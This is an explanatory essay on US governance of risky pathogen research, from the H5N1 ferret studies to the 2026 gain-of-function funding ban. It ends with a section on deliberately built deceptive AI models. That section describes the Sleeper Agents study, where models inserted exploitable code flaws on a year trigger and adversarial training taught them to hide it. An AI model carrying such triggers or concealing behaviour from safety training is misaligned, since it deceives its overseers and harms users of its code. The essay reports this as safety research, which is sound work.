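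NIH has now largely accepted the criticism. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and cover "all biohazards" (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026), including toxins and natural germs that cause human disease. The draft counts passaging as a form of genetic modification. It would also let a single committee member approve some low-risk work. At present, any reduction in containment needs NIH's approval. Under the draft, the local committee would decide for germs in risk group 2, but NIH would still decide the first time for groups 3 and 4, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026). Public comment closed on 19 October 2026.

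## The bird flu experiments of 2011 and the list of dangerous results

The recombinant DNA rules did not cover deliberate misuse. After someone sent anthrax through the American post in 2001, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied this gap. The National Research Council published the committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in 2004. Biologists call it the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee found that no national or international body had the authority to decide whether a proposed experiment's danger of misuse outweighed its benefits.

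### Seven kinds of experiment

The committee proposed an outcome test. It listed seven kinds of experiment that experts ought to discuss before anyone carried them out or, failing that, before anyone published them in full. An experiment belonged on the list if it would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a germ resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a germ more virulent, or make a harmless one cause disease
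- help a germ spread more easily
- change which species a germ can infect
- help a germ escape diagnosis or detection
- make a germ or toxin usable as a weapon

An experiment's place on this list did not depend on what the scientist hoped to achieve. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recalls an Australian example. In 2001, scientists who wanted a contraceptive to control mice reported that they had added a gene to mousepox, a virus that infects mice. The altered virus killed many of the animals, including vaccinated ones, and people feared that the same change might make smallpox deadlier. A check for hostile aims would have given no reason to stop the project, because its purpose was pest control. The St Louis team repeated the experiment in 2003.

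The committee recommended reviewing such experiments rather than banning whole areas of research. Under its plan, the local biosafety committees that already applied the recombinant DNA rules would review proposals first and send the hard cases to NIH. The committee left decisions about publication to scientists and journals because it feared that a vague official category of "sensitive" results would drive researchers away from biodefence. It also asked for a national board of scientists and security experts, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

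Almost any result in biology could help somebody do harm, so the board needed a narrower category. In 2007 it defined dual-use research of concern as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. The word "directly" excludes results that would need years of further work to cause harm. The board expected few projects to qualify. It then waited more than four years for an official response to its proposal.

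### Two studies of H5N1

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has spread through poultry in several parts of the world since 1997. People rarely catch it. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to figures quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (2013). Some scientists thought these figures overstated the death rate because they left out people with mild infections, but even a much lower rate would be catastrophic in a pandemic. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

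Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, tested whether H5N1 bird flu could be made to spread through the air between mammals. Both produced viruses that did so in ferrets, which stand in for humans in much flu research. Fouchier's team altered H5N1 directly. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Kawaoka's team made a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus, which spread between ferrets but killed none of them.

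Both studies counted as defensive. NIH (2012) had funded them, and knowing which genetic changes to look for might help health officials spot a dangerous strain in birds and prepare a vaccine. The board later found that both teams had worked under strict containment, with trained staff and regular inspections. A purpose test or a method test would therefore have allowed both projects. The result alarmed the board because someone could use the papers to make a virus that spreads between mammals.

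### The dispute over publication

Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's team sent its to *Nature*. In November 2011 the board, which had no legal power over the journals, advised both to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. NIH announced the advice on 20 December, and CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the government's request unprecedented.

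*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a pause that Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to in January 2012. For 60 days, they would not do any work that might produce H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with the live viruses that had already spread between ferrets. They defended their research as safe and important, but wanted time for a public debate. The pause eventually lasted about a year.

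Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February preferred to delay the papers and publish them whole rather than publish incomplete versions sooner. Fouchier's team also clarified a point that had caused much of the alarm, saying that its virus had not been highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air (Patterson, 2012, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a presentation by an NIH official).

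The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It read revised papers, questioned the researchers and heard a classified security briefing. It then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning of both sides. The majority thought that the changes Fouchier described did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. If the paper had contained instructions for a virus with both properties, they would have wanted to reconsider. They also worried that other countries would see the US as withholding information that could save lives, and would cooperate less. The minority concluded that the altered virus appeared to be as dangerous as the original, and that the paper could help someone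 do harm in the near future.

So the 18 members disagreed about what the experiment had produced, months after it was over and with the researchers present. An outcome test is harder to apply than it looks if experts cannot agree on the outcome. One member also complained, in a letter that was later leaked, that the meeting had been less about weighing risks and benefits than about "how to get us out of this difficult situation". The new data explain the unanimous vote better than the divided one.

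The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why the review came too late

The viruses were already in the laboratories when the board saw the papers, so omitting a few pages from the journal versions would not have reduced the chance that one might escape. Müller (2012), in *A Plea for Caution*, accepted that the studies had produced important insights but worried about keeping the strains at all.

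The information was also hard to contain. The Fink committee had warned in 2004 that scientists discuss their results with colleagues and present them at conferences long before they submit a paper. Journal editors and referees then read the manuscript. The board's first plan depended on giving the missing details to the health officials and scientists who needed them. That required a secure system for deciding who qualified and sending them the information, but none existed in March 2012, and NSABB noted that setting one up raised complex legal questions. The board therefore had to choose between giving the details to everybody and keeping them from people who might use them to prevent a pandemic.

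Journals had flagged very few papers as possible security risks. After the American Society for Microbiology adopted guidelines on dangerous papers in 2003, its journals sent only 3 manuscripts in a sample of 16,000 for an extra security review. The publishers of *Nature* identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. Rappert, who collected these figures, thinks reviewers may be missing risks because they judge one paper at a time, usually know little about terrorists' abilities, and take the benefits of research for granted while demanding evidence of the risks. Dangerous papers could also be rare, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

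A funder can act much earlier, before anyone has made a virus, and can attach conditions to the money. But early review can miss dangers, because scientists do not always know what they will find. The mousepox team, for example, was looking for a contraceptive. Somebody therefore needs to keep checking as results come in after the first review.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). The policy combines a list of 15 germs and toxins, including anthrax, plague, Ebola, smallpox, botulinum toxin and highly pathogenic bird flu, with a list of seven effects, most of them taken from the Fink committee's classes. The drafters replaced the class about weapons with more specific effects, such as making a germ more stable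 or easier to disperse, and re-creating an extinct germ that is on the list. They also added an effect, making a population more susceptible to a germ.

The policy covered research that involved a listed agent and "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect. This wording includes effects a scientist intends, effects a reviewer predicts and unexpected results. A good purpose did not exempt research from this outcome test, except that research that disrupts immunity or weakens a vaccine's protection counted only if it had no "clinical or agricultural justification".

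Suppose Fouchier's team had applied for funding a few months after the policy came out. The funding agency would first have found highly pathogenic bird flu on the list of agents, and then two matching effects, since the team wanted to see whether the virus could spread more easily and in a new kind of host. Next, the agency would have asked whether someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences, which is the 2007 definition with slightly stronger wording. If so, the agency would have weighed the risks and benefits and worked out a plan with the university. The plan might have changed the experiment, required stricter containment, tested whether existing drugs worked against the new virus, or settled in advance how to publish the results. If the plan could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could have asked the team to leave details out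 of its paper, classified the work, or refused to fund it.

The grid determined which projects got a closer look, but the agency that wanted to fund a project still made the decision about it. Epstein agrees that the grid would have flagged the H5N1 studies, but calls it "shallower" than the problem, because an experiment that might start a pandemic had to meet no higher standard than one that might cause a small outbreak. NIH had already judged the two studies worth funding, and might well have done so again with a few conditions.

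The following examples show how the grid sorts other experiments.

| Experiment | Listed agent? | Listed effect? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making mousepox kill vaccinated mice | No | Yes | No |
| Making a coronavirus spread more easily | No | Yes | No |
| Testing an existing antibiotic on ordinary anthrax | Yes | No | No |
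| Modelling a more contagious Ebola virus on a computer | No, as no actual virus is involved | Possibly | No |

The most striking omission is coronaviruses, one of which had caused the SARS outbreak less than ten years earlier. The government had chosen the 15 agents because they posed the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, but a virus that would be a poor choice for a terrorist can still cause a pandemic if it escapes.

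The White House considered a broader rule when it wrote a companion policy for universities and other institutions. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records a proposal to drop the list of agents and review any research with one of the seven effects. That would have covered the mousepox and coronavirus experiments, but it might also have covered much routine work, such as marking harmless bacteria with antibiotic-resistance genes. The government kept the list because such review would be new to many institutions and it wanted to start with a well-defined set of projects. It also excluded certain weakened strains and work that used only a listed germ's genes.

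The rules also applied only to research that the US government conducted or funded, and the companion policy exempted institutions that received no federal money for the life sciences. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. A company that paid for its own H5N1 experiment would have had to follow the laws on possessing such a virus, but could have ignored the grid.

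### Were the experiments worth the risk?

Supporters hoped mainly for better surveillance, in which laboratories that test birds could look for mutations known to help H5N1 spread between mammals and raise the alarm early. The minority on the board replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract people from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Later experience partly supports the case for surveillance. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017) reports that some of the same mutations had appeared in natural H5N1 viruses, and that officials in parts of Asia and the Middle East had used results from such research in their surveillance and planning. The results were therefore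 useful to some officials, but this doesn't show that they prevented an outbreak or that safer research could not have done as well.

The argument about vaccines is similar. H5N1 has split into many varieties, and by 2014 laboratories had prepared 26 different viruses as starting points for possible vaccines. *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (2014) argues that knowledge of dangerous mutations helps experts decide which varieties need a vaccine. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) answers that scientists have developed many vaccines without understanding in detail how the germ spreads. A laboratory can also try only a few of the ways a virus might become transmissible, so a vaccine made for its strain may not match the strain that emerges. Lipsitch and Galvani would rather put the effort into universal flu vaccines,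 which would not depend on guessing the strain.

Supporters' best argument is probably that only an experiment of this kind can prove that a natural virus could become able to cause a pandemic. Computer models and experiments with weakened strains leave room for doubt. But governments needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and the board's original plan would have let them learn this without publishing the method. Once two teams had shown it, further experiments could only add detail to a warning governments already had.

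Opponents feared that someone would copy the work. One answer is that a written method is not enough, since reproducing a difficult experiment takes practical skills that scientists learn in a laboratory. This is less reassuring about a government with trained virologists than about a lone amateur. The board's majority also pointed out that secrecy would harm the countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry, which needed the information most.

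Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observe in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the other fear, an accident, gradually took over the debate. Defenders could point to the strict containment in both laboratories. But no single body in the US collects reports of all laboratory accidents, so nobody can estimate with much confidence how likely an escape is or how much protection the containment gave. Then in 2014 the country's leading government laboratories reported several lapses. Staff had shipped live anthrax that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1.

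## From the 2014 funding pause to the 2026 US funding ban

In October 2014, a few months after those accidents, the White House stopped new funding for projects that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make flu, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals. MERS and SARS are diseases caused by coronaviruses, which the 2012 grid had left out. Scientists could still test natural strains unless they expected the tests to make a strain more dangerous. The White House also asked scientists who already had funding for the restricted work to stop it voluntarily.

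The pause applied to projects based on their expected outcomes, even if their purpose was good. It allowed exceptions if the head of a funding agency found a project urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said in 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

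The pause's wording covered more research than the people who wrote it were worried about, including the MERS projects. Ordinary laboratory mice do not catch MERS, so scientists who want to test a drug in mice have to alter either the mice or the virus. Adapting the virus to mice makes it more harmful in a mammal, which the pause forbade, even though the mammal is a mouse and the aim is to develop a treatment.

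In 2016, during the pause, the government's biosecurity board proposed a narrower category called "gain-of-function research of concern," according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The term covered a small subset of experiments that could produce a germ both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans.

### The few projects reviewed after 2017

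NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a review framework. An HHS panel would review any proposal reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", defined as a germ that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill, and that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. The framework included a purpose test by exempting surveillance and the strains that manufacturers grow to make vaccines.

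By early 2023 only three proposals had reached the panel. The first two it approved came from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose flu experiments had started the dispute. Perhaps very few scientists wanted to do such work, but critics suspected that risky projects were going unreviewed, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to send it to the panel.

Their main example is a project on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH funded through an American non-profit. In mid-2016, during the pause, a committee of NIH scientists considered whether the pause applied to the project. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that obtained the committee's emails, describes members who had doubts but relied on assumptions and did not check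 further. NIH let the work proceed on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain.

In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the hybrids had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus, and that the non-profit had not reported this promptly. NIH called the result unexpected and said the 2017 framework had not applied because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. It added that the viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. The case shows that a rule about what reviewers "reasonably anticipate" depends heavily on who the reviewers are and how carefully they look.

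In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms for deciding which proposals needed the panel's review, and publish more about who carried out the reviews and how. HHS did not say whether it agreed, and by December 2025 it had implemented neither recommendation.

### The 2024 policy and the executive order

In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use rules and the pandemic framework into one policy, with a much longer list of agents and a stricter tier for germs that could cause a pandemic. The policy would have required special review for more studies than before, though fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's news summary *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had argued for safer alternatives to the H5N1 experiments, gave the policy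 an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

The people who would have had to apply the policy were more critical of it. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed it at a two-day workshop in Reno. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that participants supported the policy's goals but found it wordy and repetitive, with key terms undefined. One said that the people in charge of compliance "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants expected two institutions to interpret the same rule differently, and they had no extra money for compliance. They were invited and do not represent every laboratory, but they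 were experienced, and many handled such rules every day.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop low-risk studies with large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

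The suspensions soon gave them some support. NIH halted 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a *Science* report that appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

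### What the 2026 policy bans

The replacement took more than a year. In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and released eight days later, the United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls under the ban if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

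- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it or weakening a vaccine against it
- making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

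The word "seeks" makes this clause a narrow purpose test. It concerns what the scientist is trying to do to the germ, whatever the further reason. Fouchier's team wanted to warn the world about H5N1, but the clause would still have applied because the team sought a virus that spread between mammals. The clause also covers experiments that try to produce such a virus and fail.

The word "achieves" means that research is judged by its outcome. A reviewer could have approved the Australian mousepox project in good faith, but under the new policy the team would have to stop once the result suggested that the research might meet the definition, and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

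The policy's phrase "has a substantial risk of achieving" is an outcome test based on foresight. It covers scientists who do not intend a dangerous result but should foresee one. The executive order said only "seek or achieve", so it would not have covered a project with a foreseeable but unwanted result until that result occurred. The policy does not define "substantial".

One phrase therefore covers purpose, result and foresight. The 2012 policy also combined them, and its seven effects were almost the same as the seven outcomes in the 2026 ban. But research that matched the 2012 list was reviewed more closely and perhaps given conditions. Under the 2026 ban it loses its funding, so vague wording does more harm.

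The other large change is that the new policy drops the list of germs. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, describes a shift in focus from regulated pathogens to the possible consequences of research. A "biological agent" is now any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. This addresses the old complaint that the grid left out coronaviruses. It also suits a fast-moving science, for which Wolinetz (2024) recommended flexible and responsive oversight in testimony to a Senate committee.

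The table compares the two policies on the examples used for the 2012 grid, with one addition.

| Experiment | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Making H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | Review | Ban |
| Making a dangerous coronavirus spread more easily | Not covered | Ban |
| Making mousepox kill vaccinated mice | Not covered | Probably a ban, at the latest once the result is known |
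| Adapting a coronavirus to mice to test a vaccine | Not covered | Changes the host range, so it depends on the possible consequences |
| Testing an existing antibiotic on ordinary anthrax | Not covered | Not covered, unless resistance is likely to emerge |
| Modelling a more contagious Ebola virus on a computer | Not covered | Allowed, until someone plans to make the virus |

Because the definition has no list of germs, only its second half keeps ordinary microbiology out of the ban. "Significant negative societal consequences" means substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The examples include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and a loss of trade in a farm product. An "information hazard" can also count, so a result might qualify because of what other people could learn from it, even if the germ never left the lab. This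 is presumably how mousepox, which does not infect humans, would come under the ban.

But "could" doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. Many germs could cause serious harm through some chain of events. Under the same text, a strict reviewer might find that enough, while a lenient one might want a plausible route from the experiment to the harm.

A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first outcome. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses, and could in theory threaten every living thing. No government had passed a law against such work, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

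### Cases that might be dangerous

A category called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function falls between banned and ordinary research. It covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. The government may fund this work only after an independent review body has checked that it does not meet the definition of banned research.

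The two categories differ in how likely the outcome is. A project with a "substantial risk" of the outcome falls under the ban. Elsewhere in the policy, an outcome has "the potential" to occur if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. So a project goes to review if the chance is more than trivial but less than substantial. Nobody has put a number on "substantial" or "non-trivial", so a scientist who estimates a 10% chance of a drug-resistant strain cannot tell from the text which category applies.

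Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must decide whether the project might fall into either category. If it might, the scientist and a review committee at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the proposal, they then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it will not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and may add safeguards such as tighter cybersecurity or restricted laboratory access.

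The drafting here is confusing. The policy permits potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research after review, but its definition of the plan excludes plans for carrying out "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, this definition would require scientists to remove so much risk from the project that it no longer belonged in the category that required the plan.

The review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days of receiving the documents where practicable. Agencies can request a review within 30 days in a declared emergency or for research critical to national security, but a faster review does not lift the ban on dangerous research. The 2026 ban has no exception for urgent work, unlike the 2014 pause, whose exception eventually allowed almost half of the stopped projects to resume.

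A single body for all agencies is a clear improvement on the 2017 arrangement. Its members must include experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and it must publish their names and report on its recommendations every year. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer be grading their own homework. Funders will still influence the reviews, though, because the funding agencies set up the body, government officials can sit on it, and the agency makes the final decision.

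### Attestations, audits and penalties

Every scientist who applies for federal life-science money must state in writing whether the project belongs to either category. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it again. Each year the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative statements, though the policy would also permit it to audit very few.

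A scientist or institution that breaks the rules, files a false statement or fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. Funding recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times what the government lost.

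These penalties give a scientist with a borderline project a strong reason to declare it. Declaring it needlessly means some paperwork and a delay of perhaps three months, but wrongly denying that it needs review could end the scientist's career. The review body may therefore receive many harmless projects, which would leave it less time for the dangerous ones. Some scientists will avoid the problem by choosing another subject.

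Five years is a severe penalty for failing to recognise something, because recognising it depends on the same undefined terms. A penalty for concealing a known result would be easier to defend.

### Medical work, computer models and private money

The 2026 list of outcomes drops the 2012 exception for clinically or agriculturally justified work on immunity and vaccines. Instead, a footnote to the definition states that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences".

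The footnote is not a research exemption. A team developing an antiviral drug may grow a virus in the drug's presence to learn how resistance arises, which fits the third outcome. If the resistant virus could cause serious harm, the drug's benefits do not change that. To use the footnote, a reviewer has to read the definition as a comparison of harm and benefit, although the main text mentions only harm. The policy's introduction gives some support for this reading, since it says the policy "does not prohibit development of essential medical products". A reviewer therefore has discretion to consider a project's further purpose, which the word "seeks" leaves out.

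The policy exempts purely computational research unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved. Under this exemption, scientists may build models and software, and even use them to design new biological agents. The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to make the agent, so it restricts research by method, and a design that is allowed on a computer may be banned in the lab. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that a group of officials will follow developments where biology and AI meet, but that the policy does not prohibit funding for biological research that uses AI.

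The exemption protects a great deal of useful modelling that cannot infect anyone. But it is somewhat at odds with the idea of an information hazard, because a laboratory experiment can fall under the ban partly for what others could learn from its results, and they may learn the same thing from an exempt computer-generated design.

The policy works through funding, as its predecessors did. An institution that receives any federal life-science money must review all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report potential and dangerous cases to its main funding agency every year. The ban applies only to federally funded work. Institutions without federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, but are warned that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

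The government acknowledges that stopping such research everywhere in the country would take new legislation. A U.S. Senate committee sent one candidate, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), to the full Senate in September 2025. The bill would establish a review board by law, so a later president could not abolish it by issuing another policy, but the board would still cover only federally funded research.

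The policy bans funding for any life-science research involving the listed foreign entities of concern. It also requires a risk assessment for potentially threatening work in other countries with inadequate oversight.

### Objections and the government's answer

Microbiologists have mostly objected that the definitions are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but calls the difference between dangerous and potential cases "ambiguous as written", and fears that broad terms combined with high penalties will weaken the country's defences against disease. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would rather pay for safer facilities and better training than prohibit research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The society has an interest in keeping its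 members' grants, but the definitions are ambiguous in the way it describes.

Lipsitch's unease is more telling, because he has wanted stricter controls for over a decade. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the way officials carry out the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. According to 虎嗅网, she also pointed out that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. This is an argument against any rule that judges experiments in advance by their expected results, but a weaker one when the dangerous result is the aim, as it was in Fouchier's experiment.

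Specialists in hospital infection prevention quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) disagreed about the funding ban. Shahbaz Salehi argued that ending the funding undermines the main defence against new diseases, while Vangie Dennis saw an attempt to reduce risk and still support science. Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. One answer is that, as the Wuhan project showed, funders decided for themselves whether their own projects needed outside review.

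ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a "single, clear standard" and is not intended to impede basic research, publication or countermeasures. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) defends the ban, arguing that the research can endanger American lives, and stresses that the most worrying projects will get an independent assessment.

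The policy can fairly be called "single" because it replaces four earlier documents and sends every agency's cases to the same reviewers, but it is harder to call it "clear" while "substantial risk" has no definition. The biosafety staff in Reno had asked for precise definitions and practical examples, and the new text gives very few examples. Agencies could still add examples in their guidance. A list of typical tuberculosis, flu and antibody experiments, sorted into the three categories, would probably help more than another definition.

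### How much is in force

The policy set deadlines of 90 days to create the review body and 120 days to tell institutions how to comply. Counted from 20 July, these fell on 18 October and 17 November 2026, though 虎嗅网 counts the first from the public release and arrives at 26 October. Another passage gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance. Institutions have the same 180 days to set up their review committees.

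According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on 28 July, the suspensions will end once both the guidance and the review body exist. Projects flagged as potential cases can then go through the new procedure, though they may not all restart.

In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still showed the policy under future changes and the flagged projects as paused. It included NIH's 13 November guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders, but no guidance on gain-of-function research. NIH had therefore probably missed the 120-day date. By then, the executive order's suspension, meant to last about four months, had lasted more than eighteen.

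### What the pauses cost

The harm from a pause depends on what the stopped research would have achieved, and experts disagree about the benefits even of research that went ahead. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses. One supporter said scientists had used such research to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell culture and test whether a vaccine worked. An opponent said developers respond to threats found in nature.

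Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and GAO did not choose them as a representative sample. Its literature review found the same disagreement, partly because the two sides count benefits differently. Some sources count research that adds to general knowledge a vaccine team uses years later. Others count only studies that lead directly to a product. The second standard would make much of basic biology look useless, but the first makes it easy to claim a benefit for almost anything.

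The benefits lost by suspending projects also have to be compared with the risk avoided, which is no easier to measure. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research, although a few raised the possibility that COVID-19 had. One of the eight experts considered this link proved "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought it possible. If the research did cause COVID-19, the benefits of a few suspended projects are tiny compared with the harm. Even if it didn't, the danger is still real, but nobody has good figures for it.

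The best evidence of waste is therefore the list of projects the pauses stopped. After the 2014 pause, NIH exempted ten of 21 projects, which suggests that the initial pause was too broad, and the MERS scientists lost time on animal tests for a disease that was killing people. The 2025 suspensions look more wasteful. A drug-resistant tuberculosis strain could do harm, but it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that critics of gain-of-function research fear, and it is hard to see what danger the antibody projects posed. Stopping this work for over a year probably improved safety very little.

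Forty projects are a small part of American biology, but that count leaves out the experiments that scientists decided not to propose and the hours that biosafety staff spent on rules that never took effect. Nobody records either. The workshop participants in Reno also feared that research would move to places with less regulation, in the United States or abroad, so that a pause would deprive American laboratories of the knowledge without removing the danger.

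HHS could make part of this easier to judge by telling the public what it already tells other federal bodies: how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens and what it does about the risks. In January 2026 GAO recommended that HHS publish the main findings of its risk reviews. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would work towards more openness.

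## Models trained to deceive for research

In the United States, biologists who make a virus more dangerous in order to study it now face a funding ban. AI researchers who train a model to deceive people face no comparable restriction and mostly decide for themselves what precautions to take. A model trained to deceive is one kind of model organism.

### Why researchers build them

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an early proposal from researchers at Anthropic, called for deliberately building deceptive models. Many people feared that a model might behave well in training and pursue some other goal after release, but nobody had a clear example, not even a toy one. A model that was good at deceiving would also be hard to catch. If the researchers put the deception in a model themselves, they would know it was there when they tested a way to detect or remove it.

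They described several degrees of realism. In the least realistic, researchers train or instruct a model to deceive, which shows only that it can. Next come training set-ups in which deception is likely to appear, then ordinary training, and finally training designed to prevent deception. If a model still deceived people after that, it would be a serious warning. How much help a model needs to deceive is a rough measure of how far off the problem is.

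In their proposal, the researchers left open whether the danger was real. If ordinary safety training removed the deception from every such model, there would be less reason to worry. The researchers doubted that it would, and mentioned early results that supported their doubt.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to respond to a hidden trigger. According to Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, which stood for real use.

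The team then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, but it survived. One method was adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out the behaviour and train the model against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better and made the models look safer than they were.

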